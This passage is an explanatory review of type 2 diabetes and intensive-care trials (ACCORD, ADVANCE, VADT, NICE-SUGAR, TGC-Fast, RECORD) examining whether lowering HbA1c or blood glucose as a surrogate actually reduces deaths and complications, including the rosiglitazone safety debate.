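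The last row of the table shows the trial's primary outcome, the main test its designers chose in advance. Trials of diabetes drugs often use this combination, called MACE (major adverse cardiovascular events). It counts each patient once, at the first event, and treats a death the same as a nonfatal heart attack, though few patients would consider them equal. The intensive group had 49 fewer nonfatal heart attacks and 41 more cardiovascular deaths, which nearly cancelled out in the total (352 patients, against 371 in the standard group). A reader who saw only the primary outcome would have concluded that intensive control made little difference.

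The trial also had less power to detect a benefit than its designers had planned. They expected 2.9% of the standard group to have a primary outcome each year for 5.6 years, which would have produced about 1,400 events across both groups. Because the trial stopped early and events were rarer than expected, it recorded 723. The primary result is compatible with anything from a 22% reduction to a slight increase.

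The drop in nonfatal heart attacks may partly reflect the rise in deaths, since a heart attack that kills the patient isn't counted as nonfatal. Heart attacks caused 19 deaths in the intensive group and 13 in the standard group. Another 86 and 67 deaths were unexpected or presumed to be cardiovascular, and some of these were probably from unwitnessed heart attacks. If all of them were, the totals for fatal and nonfatal heart attacks combined would be about 291 and 315, and the reduction would shrink from 24% to about 8%. That assumption is extreme, and a patient can appear twice in these totals.

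Intensive treatment also led to more hypoglycemia and weight gain. Episodes of hypoglycemia that needed medical help occurred at a rate of 3.1% a year in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group had severe hypoglycemia during the trial. After three years, the average patient had gained 3.5 kg with intensive treatment and 0.4 kg with standard treatment. About a quarter of the intensive group gained more than 10 kg, according to Diabetes on the Net. Per 1,000 patients treated for a year, intensive treatment was associated with 3 more deaths, 21 more episodes of hypoglycemia needing medical help and about 3 fewer nonfatal heart attacks.

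### Benefits to the heart, eyes and kidneys

The American College of Physicians' *Intensive therapy associated with decreases in certain cardiovascular events* (2014) summarizes a later analysis by the trial's researchers of ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood. Heart attacks, unstable angina (chest pain that comes on at rest or is getting worse) and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries were all less common with intensive treatment. Chance is unlikely to have reduced all three if the treatment was harming the coronary arteries, so the finding makes it more likely that lower glucose protected those arteries and that the extra cardiovascular deaths had some other cause.

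Intensive treatment most clearly benefited the eyes. According to Diabetes on the Net's *ACCORD study design*, patients who had received intensive treatment had 58% lower odds of retinopathy progressing in the follow-up study. As in the DCCT, the benefit persisted after treatment ended. For the kidneys, intensive treatment delayed albumin leakage into the urine but did not clearly reduce kidney failure.

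These results fit the official status of HbA1c as a validated surrogate for microvascular complications. In ACCORD, the group treated to a lower HbA1c had healthier retinas, as the lower HbA1c predicted, but did not have the fewer deaths it also predicted.

### After the treatment stopped

In 2008, doctors moved the intensive group to the standard target, and HbA1c in that group rose. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for doctors, reports that 7.6% of the intensive group and 6.4% of the standard group had died by five years, a significant difference. But these figures include the deaths from before the switch. Subtracting them leaves about 133 later deaths in the intensive group and 125 in the standard group. Most of the excess deaths at five years had therefore occurred before the switch.

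*Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports outcomes a median of 8.8 years after randomization for the 8,601 participants who agreed to further follow-up. The two groups no longer differed clearly in total deaths or the primary outcome, but cardiovascular deaths were still more common in the group that had received intensive treatment. In the UKPDS, the intensively treated group had fewer deaths long after treatment ended, but ACCORD's participants were older, already had damaged arteries, and received intensive treatment for less than four years.

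The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.35 in the 2008 report. In the 2016 paper, it was 1.49 for the treatment period and 1.20 for the whole nine years. Dilution would explain the lower overall ratio, since that ratio averages the years of treatment with the years after. The confidence intervals show roughly how much weight each period carries, and with those weights the ratio must have been close to 1.0 after treatment. On these figures, the excess of cardiovascular deaths neither continued nor reversed once intensive treatment stopped.

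The difference between 1.35 and 1.49 is harder to explain, since both figures describe the treatment period. The 2008 paper used data up to December 10, 2007, about two months before the treatment ended. The classification of deaths also matters. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, used the same cutoff but reported 109 cardiovascular deaths in the standard group, compared with 94 in the 2008 paper. Both papers reported 135 in the intensive group. The 15 additional deaths lower the ratio of the counts from 1.44 to 1.24, a larger change than the difference between 1.35 and 1.49.

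The confidence interval around the later hazard ratio of 1.49 (1.19 to 1.87) implies about 300 cardiovascular deaths, because the variance of the log hazard ratio in a trial with two equal groups is about 4 divided by the number of events. The 2008 paper reported 229, and two more months of treatment would have added only about 11 at the earlier rate. The later analysis probably reclassified some deaths or counted a longer period as the treatment phase. The confidence intervals overlap so much that 1.49 isn't evidence of greater harm than 1.35. Death from any cause is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on judging the cause of each death.

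### What randomization can establish

Patients were randomly assigned to the two strategies, so a difference in deaths between the groups must come from the strategy or from luck. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes the institute's director, Elizabeth Nabel, saying that the intensive strategy "causes harm in these especially high-risk patients", and a randomized trial can support such a causal claim.

Randomization doesn't identify which part of the strategy caused the harm, because patients weren't randomly assigned to have hypoglycemia, gain weight or take rosiglitazone. Doctors adjusted each patient's drugs according to how that patient was doing, so patients who took the most drugs differed in other ways from those who took few. If the sickest patients needed the most insulin, insulin would be associated with more deaths even if it were harmless. Gerstein and colleagues warn that comparing such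 groups was unlikely to identify a cause or rule one out, and that any candidate cause would need to be tested in a new trial.

### Could it have been chance?

The statistical evidence for harm is modest. The p-value for total deaths was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 25 trials if the treatment had no effect. Gerstein and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. They ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups, and calculated a 54% chance that at least one would look significant by chance alone (1 − 0.95^15). The safety committee also looked at the data repeatedly, and a committee that stops a trial when a difference becomes worrying is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated that difference.

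The deaths after the treatment ended don't show whether the treatment or chance caused the excess, because in either case the excess should have stopped growing by then. Two other large trials from the same period, ADVANCE and VADT, found no significant increase in deaths.

There are also reasons to doubt that the extra deaths were due to chance. Death is hard to miscount, and the increase was similar across the prespecified subgroups. There had also been earlier warnings. Besides the UGDP, Hoogwerf cites a trial in 153 American veterans, in which 24 men on intensive treatment and 16 on conventional treatment had cardiovascular events (p = 0.10). Even someone who attributes the ACCORD deaths to chance has to take the reduction in nonfatal heart attacks seriously, because its p-value was 0.004.

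The trial gives much stronger evidence that intensive control did not reduce deaths than that it increased them. The 15% reduction in deaths predicted from the UKPDS gradient is almost four standard errors from the observed result. Even if the whole increase in deaths was due to chance, the prediction was wrong for this strategy in these patients.

### Hypoglycemia

Hypoglycemia was the obvious possible cause of the deaths. Severe episodes were about three times as common in the intensive group, and there is a plausible mechanism. Low glucose makes the body release adrenaline and related hormones, which can disturb the rhythm of a damaged heart and kill within minutes.

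But the experts who reviewed each death, without knowing the patient's group, judged only one death in each group to be probably related to hypoglycemia. They could easily have missed some, because a death from hypoglycemia at home may look like any other sudden death unless someone measures glucose at the time. The intensive group also had 19 more deaths in the unexpected or presumed cardiovascular category. On the other hand, it had fewer deaths that the experts attributed to a disturbed heart rhythm (4 against 10).

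About 570 more patients had severe hypoglycemia in the intensive group than in the standard group (11.1% of 5,128). Severe hypoglycemia would have had to kill nearly one in ten of these additional patients to explain all 54 extra deaths. Less severe episodes, which were presumably far more common, could also have contributed.

*Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* describes a later analysis of ACCORD in which, among patients who reported severe hypoglycemia, the death rate was higher in the standard group than in the intensive group. This doesn't mean that intensive treatment made hypoglycemia safer, because hypoglycemia may have been a sign of poor health more often in the standard group. A fairly healthy person can have an episode while aiming for an HbA1c of 6%, but someone who has one while aiming for 7.5% is more likely to be frail, to have failing kidneys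 that clear insulin slowly, or to be eating badly because of another illness.

Riddle and colleagues also adjusted for weight change and for hypoglycemia that needed medical help. If these explained the excess deaths, the adjustment should have moved the hazard ratio for intensive treatment toward 1, but it stayed about the same, at 1.25. The adjustment is imperfect because it misses hypoglycemic episodes that nobody noticed, and because hypoglycemia and death can share causes that the researchers did not measure. Even so, the result makes severe hypoglycemia an unlikely explanation for most of the excess deaths.

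### Speed, drugs and weight

Death rates did not rise while HbA1c was falling fastest, although some doctors suspected that the speed of the fall caused the deaths. In the first four months, HbA1c fell by about 1.4 percentage points in the intensive group and by 0.6 in the standard group. Gerstein and colleagues found that the groups' death rates began to separate after one year. Riddle and colleagues found that the rates were equal for the first two years and that the intensive group's rate was twice as high during the third. A delayed effect is possible, but its mechanism would have to cause no visible damage for at least a year.

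Riddle and colleagues also compared patients whose HbA1c fell by different amounts. The size of the fall in the first four months had no relationship with later deaths. After full adjustment, each additional percentage point of reduction in the first year was associated with a 15% lower risk of death. If speed were the main danger, one would expect larger reductions to be associated with a higher risk. However, this isn't good evidence that rapid lowering is safe, because patients whose HbA1c falls easily may be healthier in other ways.

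Rosiglitazone was the most suspected drug. In the intensive group, 91.2% of patients took it, compared with 57.5% in the standard group, so it would have had to roughly double users' death rate to explain the hazard ratio of 1.22 by itself. An effect that large would have been hard to miss in the standard group, where users and non-users were almost equally common. The researchers' first analyses found no sign that rosiglitazone or any other single drug accounted for the deaths, but a smaller contribution from rosiglitazone remains possible.

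Drug combinations are harder to rule out. Wilson suggests they may have been responsible because so many patients in the intensive group took at least three kinds of tablet. Several classes of drug at various doses, with or without insulin, make dozens of regimens, most of which would have too few deaths to analyze. The patients on the largest combinations were also those whose diabetes was hardest to control. Hoogwerf says that no combination stood out in the trial's analyses, but with only 460 deaths, they could easily have missed a dangerous one.

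Weight gain was large enough to affect health over a lifetime, but it is less likely to raise deaths by a fifth within three years, and the trial's analyses did not link it to the excess deaths. Fluid retention, which was also more common with intensive treatment, could act faster by straining a weak heart. However, heart failure contributed to 23 deaths in the intensive group and 16 in the standard group, a difference too small to explain much of the excess.

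Hoogwerf suggests that the stress of the regimen may also have contributed to the deaths. Patients had complicated treatment schedules, and staff often told them their HbA1c was too high when it was already below the level guidelines recommended. The trial did not measure stress, so this remains speculation.

### The patients whose HbA1c stayed high

Riddle and colleagues tested the assumption, which many people made after the trial, that very low glucose was the danger. If it was, the deaths should have been concentrated among intensive patients with the lowest HbA1c. For each patient, they averaged the four-monthly HbA1c results since the start of treatment. These averages overlapped between the groups more than the medians suggest. In the intensive group, the average was at or above 7% at 40.5% of visits, even though the target was below 6%.

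Within the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66% higher risk of death (confidence interval 46 to 89%), and the risk rose steadily as average HbA1c increased from 6% to 9%. In the standard group, the risk was 14% higher per point, but the confidence interval included no effect, and the risk was lowest at an average HbA1c between 7% and 8%. Riddle and colleagues compared the risk curves for the two groups, and intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only when average HbA1c was above 7%. Patients whose HbA1c fell little or not at all in the first year of intensive treatment also seemed to have a higher risk.

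In ACCORD, lower HbA1c was associated with fewer deaths among patients on intensive treatment, yet the intensive group had both lower HbA1c and more deaths than the standard group. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse. In the DCCT, a patient's treatment group had added little to HbA1c as a predictor of complications, but in ACCORD, patients in the intensive group died at 1.82 times the rate of patients in the standard group with the same average HbA1c.

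The data would look similar whether the intensive strategy killed the patients who responded badly to it and spared the others, or had no effect on anyone's survival. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 600 have diabetes that responds easily to treatment, and 3% of them die. The other 400 have resistant diabetes, and 8% of them die. Each group therefore has 50 deaths.

With intensive treatment, the 600 patients who respond easily end up below 7%, and only the 400 resistant patients stay above it. With standard treatment, doctors leave nearly everyone between 7 and 8%, including those who could easily have gone lower. Among patients above 7%, 8% die in the intensive group and 5% in the standard group, so the intensive strategy appears to raise their risk by 60%, although it has harmed no one. The comparison is misleading because patients in the intensive group stay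 above 7% only when treatment fails, whereas most patients in the standard group stay there because doctors follow the plan.

Such sorting probably explains some of the pattern, but it can't explain the 54 extra deaths overall, because it affects only how deaths are distributed within each group, not the group's total. Riddle and colleagues acknowledge that they planned the analysis after the trial had begun and that many events during treatment could have influenced the results. Their finding makes it less likely that low HbA1c itself was lethal, since the patients with the lowest values did best. But those patients may have been the healthiest to begin with, so the finding doesn't prove that a low value is safe for everyone.

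Hoogwerf, who disclosed that he was about to join the drug company Eli Lilly, also doubted that low glucose was to blame, partly because both groups in ACCORD had lower death rates than patients in other diabetes studies. This argument is weaker, because good treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol could have lowered deaths in both groups without explaining why one group did worse than the other.

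Shakiba and colleagues concluded that intensive treatment had reduced deaths by 36%, with a hazard ratio of 0.64 (0.39 to 0.92). They used G-estimation, a method that estimates the effect of the treatment patients actually received when treatment and HbA1c affect each other over time. But they defined intensive treatment as taking two or more glucose-lowering drugs, whatever the patient's HbA1c target. By that definition, patients in the standard group departed from their assigned treatment at 66.4% of visits, even though the protocol allowed them to take several drugs.

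The result therefore reflects a different comparison from the one the trial randomized. It is also valid only if the researchers measured everything that affected both the choice of drugs and the risk of death. If doctors withdrew drugs from patients who were already dying, for example, taking fewer drugs would look dangerous. Shakiba and colleagues also report a rate of 13 cardiovascular deaths per 10,000 patient-years, but their count of 323 deaths over about 35,600 patient-years gives 91 per 10,000. Their estimate is not a good reason to set aside the randomized result.

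Edward Boyko, who wrote the editorial accompanying Riddle's analysis, suggested investigating whether the harm came from continuing to pursue intensive treatment in patients whose glucose did not improve, according to a news report by Kalvaitis. ACCORD's rules made such continued treatment likely, because a patient whose HbA1c stayed at 7.5% kept qualifying for more drugs and higher doses, with all of their side effects and little of the expected reduction in glucose. A direct test would enroll patients whose HbA1c is still above 7% on several drugs, then randomly assign them either to further increases in treatment or to a higher target.

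## Did the other trials of intensive glucose control agree?

Two other large trials compared intensive with standard control in type 2 diabetes while ACCORD was under way. ADVANCE was slightly larger than ACCORD and lowered HbA1c gradually to almost the same level. VADT was much smaller but produced a wider gap in HbA1c between its groups. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups in either trial.

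### ADVANCE

*Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes in Patients* (ADVANCE Collaborative Group, 2008) reports on 11,140 patients at 215 centers in 20 countries. The patients were at least 55 years old and had vascular disease or at least one risk factor for it. Their average HbA1c at the start was 7.5%, and the trial excluded anyone who clearly needed long-term insulin. The intensive group took gliclazide, a sulfonylurea, and doctors added other drugs as needed to reach an HbA1c of 6.5% or less. Doctors treated the standard group according to local guidelines.

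HbA1c fell slowly, by about half a percentage point in the first six months of intensive treatment. By the end, it averaged 6.5% in the intensive group and 7.3% in the standard group. The average gap over the whole trial was 0.67 points.

In ADVANCE, 8.9% of the intensive group and 9.6% of the standard group died over a median of five years. The observational gradient from the UKPDS predicts about 10% fewer deaths for a gap in HbA1c of 0.67 points (1 − 0.86^0.67). ADVANCE found 7% fewer, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 6% more, so the result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect. The result for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined was also compatible with both no effect and the reduction of about one sixth that the researchers had expected from a gap of this size. This was partly because these events occurred at a rate of 2.2% a year instead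 of the 3.0% they had planned for.

The clearest benefit was to the kidneys, where new or worsening disease affected 4.1% of the intensive group and 5.2% of the standard group. Lower glucose may not have been the only cause of the trial's benefits. Patients in the intensive group averaged 31 study visits, compared with 11 in the standard group, and their systolic blood pressure was slightly lower by the end. The researchers estimate that the difference in blood pressure explains up to a quarter or a third of the 10% reduction in the trial's main outcome, which combined large-vessel and small-vessel events.

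### VADT

The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) enrolled 1,791 American veterans whose diabetes had responded poorly to treatment. According to *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* (2009), they had lived with diabetes for an average of 11.5 years, and 40% had already had a cardiovascular event. Nearly all were men, and the participants' average HbA1c was 9.4%. Doctors aimed for normal HbA1c in the intensive group and 8 to 9% in the standard group. The groups reached medians of 6.9% and 8.4%, respectively.

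VADT bears on two suspected causes of the ACCORD deaths, the rapid drop in HbA1c and drug side effects. HbA1c in VADT's intensive group fell by about 2.5 percentage points within roughly six months, a larger drop than in ACCORD. *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two groups took much the same drugs, with only slightly higher doses of some in the intensive group. A side effect of one drug was therefore less likely to distort the comparison.

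The trial was too small to settle either question. Its hazard ratio for death was 1.07, with a confidence interval that includes both the 22% increase in ACCORD and the 7% decrease in ADVANCE. Based on the UKPDS gradient, an HbA1c gap of 1.5 points should mean about 20% fewer deaths, which is just outside the interval.

The table shows hazard ratios for intensive versus standard control, with 95% confidence intervals. Where a cell gives two percentages, the first is for the intensive group.

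| Trial | Target | HbA1c reached | Early fall with intensive control | Death | Major cardiovascular events | Kidneys and eyes | Severe hypoglycemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | below 6.0% | 6.4% and 7.5% | 1.4 points in 4 months | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | less albumin in urine, less retinopathy | 16.2% and 5.1% |
| ADVANCE | 6.5% or less | 6.5% and 7.3% | about 0.5 points in 6 months | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06) | less albumin in urine, no clear effect on retinopathy | 2.7% and 1.5% |
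| VADT | normal, and 1.5 points below the standard group | 6.9% and 8.4% | about 2.5 points in 6 months | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) | slower rise in albumin in urine, no other clear effect | 21.1% and 9.9% |

The VADT hypoglycemia figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. Severe hypoglycemia was far less common in ADVANCE than in the other two trials, probably because its patients started with lower HbA1c and fewer needed insulin. VADT's cardiovascular outcome included heart failure, surgery for vascular disease and amputation, which made it broader than the outcomes used in the other trials.

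### Did the early gains last?

In the UKPDS, patients kept the benefit of early intensive treatment for decades. VADT at first seemed to show a lasting benefit too. *Follow-up of glycemic control and cardiovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2015) reports a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) for major cardiovascular events after about ten years, and 8.6 fewer events per 1,000 patient-years. Death rates did not differ.

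Five years later, the cardiovascular benefit had faded. Reaven and colleagues found an overall hazard ratio of 0.91 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.06). For death, the ratio was 1.02 (0.88 to 1.18). Quality of life was almost the same in both groups, at 63.8 and 62.2 on a 100-point scale, where the researchers considered a 5-point difference meaningful.

They also split the follow-up by when the groups' HbA1c differed. The gap had shrunk to 0.2 or 0.3 points within three years of the trial's end. In the first ten years, which included nearly all the time that HbA1c differed, the intensive group had 17% fewer cardiovascular events. In years 11 to 15, it had 26% more, although the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 75% more. Adjusting for each patient's average HbA1c shrank the reduction in the first ten years from 17% to 6%, so HbA1c could account for most of the benefit. Only HbA1c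 from the most recent three years helped to predict events.

These results suggest that lower glucose modestly protected the veterans' hearts, but only while their glucose stayed lower. However, the comparison in the later period is weak because it includes only the 633 people who had not yet had an event. If intensive treatment had delayed heart attacks in vulnerable patients, more of those patients would have reached year 11 without an event in the intensive group, and their later events would make the treatment look worse. The split into earlier and later periods was also exploratory.

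ADVANCE's follow-up study, ADVANCE-ON, published by Zoungas, Chalmers and colleagues in 2014, found no lasting difference in deaths or major cardiovascular events after about ten years. Both hazard ratios were 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08). A review, *Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, likewise finds that the follow-ups of ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT showed no legacy effect like the one in the DCCT and the UKPDS.

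The patients' stage of disease may explain the contrast. UKPDS patients began treatment soon after diagnosis, whereas many of the veterans already had narrowed arteries. In a VADT substudy, patients with less calcium in their coronary arteries, a sign of less advanced disease, benefited more from intensive treatment. Reaven and colleagues also point out that the recent trials treated blood pressure and cholesterol much more aggressively, which may have left less for glucose control to prevent.

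### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials and gives more weight to those that provide more information. Turnbull, Abraira and colleagues (2009) pooled ACCORD, ADVANCE, VADT and the main UKPDS comparison, with a total of 27,049 participants. *Effect of intensive glucose lowering treatment on all cause mortality, cardiovascular death* (Boussageon, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues, 2011) pooled 13 trials, and a 2013 review for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, pooled 28. The smaller trials added few events, so all three analyses mostly reflect the four trials in the 2009 analysis.

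The table gives the risk with intensive control relative to standard control. The intervals are 95% except in the Boussageon column, where they are 99%.

| Outcome | Turnbull and colleagues | Boussageon and colleagues | Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20) | 1.04 (0.91 to 1.19) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.42) | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) | 1.06 (0.94 to 1.21) |
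| Heart attack (nonfatal only in the last two columns) | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.96) | 0.87 (0.77 to 0.98) |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 2.48 (1.91 to 3.21) | 2.33 (1.62 to 3.36) | 2.18 (1.53 to 3.11) |

For microvascular disease, the Cochrane review found a 12% reduction in combined events (5 to 18%).

Turnbull and colleagues concluded that intensive control modestly reduced major cardiovascular events, while Boussageon and colleagues, with nearly the same estimates, called the balance of benefit and risk uncertain. They disagree partly about how much proof to require. Turnbull's group reported a hazard ratio of 0.91 for major cardiovascular events, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.99. A 99% interval from the same data would run from about 0.82 to 1.01, which includes the possibility of no effect.

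*Intensive glycaemic control for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Hemmingsen, Lund and colleagues, 2011) applied an even stricter standard, trial sequential analysis, which treats each new meta-analysis as another look at accumulating data and requires stronger evidence while the data are incomplete. By this standard, the evidence did not yet establish the reduction in nonfatal heart attacks, but it did rule out a reduction in deaths of more than 10%.

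Readers also disagree about how to value the outcomes. Boussageon's group found a 15% reduction in heart attacks and calculated that doctors would have to treat 117 to 150 patients for five years to prevent one. Over the same period, treating 15 to 52 patients would cause one severe hypoglycemic episode. A doctor who considers a heart attack far worse than a severe episode might accept that trade-off, especially for a patient whose drugs rarely cause hypoglycemia, but a doctor who looks first at survival has no reason to accept it.

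Intensive control may also help some patients more than the average effect suggests. Turnbull and colleagues found 16% fewer major cardiovascular events among patients without previous macrovascular disease and no reduction among those who had it. This fits the VADT substudy on coronary calcium. But Turnbull and colleagues' finding was exploratory, with a p-value of 0.04, so it may be due to chance.

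### Albumin, dialysis and sight

Microvascular benefit is the most consistent argument for intensive control, but "microvascular" covers outcomes of very different importance. In ADVANCE, major microvascular events included a large amount of albumin in a urine test, as well as dialysis and blindness from diabetes. Albumin in the urine is itself a surrogate for kidney failure, and most of the trial's kidney benefit was a reduction in this surrogate.

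ADVANCE's percentages imply that about 12 fewer patients per 1,000 had large amounts of albumin in the urine after five years of intensive treatment than with standard treatment. About 2 fewer needed dialysis or a transplant or died of kidney disease, but that difference could easily be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.38 to 1.08). The number whose blood creatinine doubled, a sign that the kidneys are filtering much less, was no lower. But about 12 more patients per 1,000 had severe hypoglycemia, and about 21 more spent at least a day in hospital.

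The follow-up study strengthened the case that intensive control protects the kidneys. Over about ten years, 29 patients in the original intensive group and 53 in the standard group developed kidney failure, a hazard ratio of 0.54 (0.34 to 0.85). This is some of the best evidence in type 2 diabetes that an early difference in albumin can lead to a difference in how many patients need dialysis. The absolute difference was small: 24 people among more than 11,000, or one case avoided for roughly every 230 patients assigned to intensive control.

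The evidence on sight is weaker. ADVANCE found no significant effect on retinopathy or worsening vision, but few of its patients needed laser treatment, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. VADT found no clear effect on the eyes either. In 2017, Zoungas and colleagues analysed individual patient records from the four large trials and found 20% fewer kidney events (12 to 28%) and 13% fewer eye events (0 to 24%) with intensive control. The kidney outcome again combined albumin with kidney failure, and the eye outcome included changes visible only on examination. None of these trials showed that intensive control prevents blindness in type 2 diabetes. Blindness is now so rare that few cases occur over five years, even among 27,000 patients.

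### Glucose at the bedside

Doctors in intensive care use a different proxy, the glucose reading taken at the bedside every few hours. Severe illness raises glucose even in people without diabetes, because stress hormones make the liver release more of it. Patients with higher readings die more often, and many of these deaths occur within weeks, so researchers can test the proxy directly against survival.

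In 2001, Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, reported a trial of 1,548 patients on ventilators in a surgical intensive care unit, most of whom had had heart surgery. The tight-control group received insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. The comparison group received insulin only if glucose rose above 215 mg/dL, with a target of 180 to 200. In the tight-control group, 4.6% of patients died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% in the comparison group. Many hospitals adopted tight control because of this result.

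NICE-SUGAR, a 2009 trial of 6,104 patients in several countries, found instead that tight glucose control increased deaths. It compared a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with one of 180 or below. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), or one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Glucose fell to 40 mg/dL or lower in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

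TGC-Fast, a Belgian trial published in 2023, randomized 9,230 intensive care patients either to a blood glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL or to insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. After 90 days, 10.5% of the tight-control group and 10.1% of the other group had died, a difference easily explained by chance. Both groups spent equally long in intensive care.

Feeding was one important difference between these trials. In the 2001 Leuven trial, doctors gave patients glucose and nutrition through a vein from early on, which raises blood glucose. In TGC-Fast, doctors withheld intravenous nutrition for the first week, and median morning glucose in the less strictly treated group was only 140 mg/dL. Tight control may have helped in 2001 partly by correcting high blood glucose that the feeding had made worse. The Leuven trial also took place at a single center and stopped early because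 of its favorable results, which tends to exaggerate a benefit.

Doctors in TGC-Fast followed a computer algorithm for insulin doses, and only 1.0% of the tight-control group had glucose below 40 mg/dL. Hypoglycemia was more common in NICE-SUGAR, so it is a plausible cause of the extra deaths in that trial. But about 5% of Leuven's tight-control group had glucose that low, and the group still had a lower death rate than the comparison group, so hypoglycemia can't be the whole explanation. The three trials also differed in patients, feeding and monitoring, so nobody can isolate the cause by comparing them.

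### What was peculiar to ACCORD

In all three type 2 trials of the 2000s, intensive control caused more severe hypoglycemia and slowed the rise of albumin in the urine. None of the trials showed a reduction in deaths. A reduction in heart attacks was clear in ACCORD and appears in the pooled results, but neither ADVANCE nor VADT could demonstrate it alone. Only ACCORD showed a clear benefit to the retina.

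Only ACCORD found a significant increase in deaths. The gap between its hazard ratio of 1.22 and ADVANCE's 0.93 is fairly large, though chance could have produced it. If the true effect were the same in both trials, a gap at least that wide would occur in about one in 60 such pairs of trials. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a real difference, because ACCORD stopped early and people chose to compare these trials because their results looked so different. Still, the gap is reason to suspect that the two strategies had different effects on survival. If they did, a pooled ratio near 1 describes neither of them well.

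A low HbA1c can't by itself explain the difference in deaths between ACCORD and ADVANCE, since their intensive groups ended at almost the same level, 6.4% and 6.5%. But ADVANCE patients started closer to the target, took years to reach it and gained little weight. Only 17% were taking a drug of rosiglitazone's class at the end of the trial, whereas 91% took rosiglitazone during ACCORD. The ADVANCE Collaborative Group found no sign of harm to the heart or blood vessels in patients who started with an HbA1c similar to that of ACCORD's patients. In VADT, HbA1c fell further than in ACCORD without a significant rise in deaths. This is some evidence against a rapid fall in HbA1c as the cause, but with fewer than 1,800 patients, VADT could have missed an increase in deaths as large as ACCORD's.

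## Can two drugs lower HbA1c equally and differ in outcomes?

Rosiglitazone, which 91% of ACCORD's intensive group took, went on sale in the United States in 1999. The FDA then approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered glucose or HbA1c. According to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020), the trials usually lasted a year at most and often excluded patients with heart disease. Companies generally had to treat only 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for a year.

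That minimum comes to about 350 patient-years. Even if 2% of patients a year had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, a company would have seen about seven such events among patients on its drug, too few to detect a 40% increase.

### Rosiglitazone

In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 rosiglitazone trials, which included 27,847 patients in total. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* recounts that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than with placebo or other drugs (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The odds of cardiovascular death were 64% higher, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no increase. An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased cardiac risk, and the agency added a prominent warning to the drug's label.

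The analysis had weaknesses. Most of the trials were short, few patients had heart attacks, and the trials were not designed to count them. With so few events, the increase in heart attacks was not statistically significant under some methods. However, the manufacturer and the FDA each found a similar increase in their own analyses.

The RECORD trial was already under way, because European regulators had asked for one in 2000. It comes close to directly testing whether two treatments can control HbA1c equally and still differ in outcomes. *Rosiglitazone RECORD study* (Home, Jones and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. The patients had an HbA1c between 7.1 and 9.0% on metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the rest added whichever of the two older drugs they were not already taking. In both groups, doctors adjusted doses to bring HbA1c to 7.0% or below.

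*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results for the 4,447 patients after an average of 5.5 years. Cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions combined were equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), which is compatible both with Nissen and Wolski's estimate and with no harm.

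However, *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure* reports that in an interim analysis, 1.7% of the rosiglitazone group had developed heart failure, compared with 0.8% of the other group (hazard ratio 2.24, 1.27 to 3.97). Rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart, and an HbA1c test can't detect this effect.

In 2010, European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, and the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their glucose with other drugs. Critics had questioned RECORD because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, so the FDA asked for an independent review of the trial's data. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the reviewers confirmed the original findings. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015. Whether rosiglitazone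 causes heart attacks remains unsettled, but the evidence that it causes heart failure is strong.

### The 2008 guidance and its replacement

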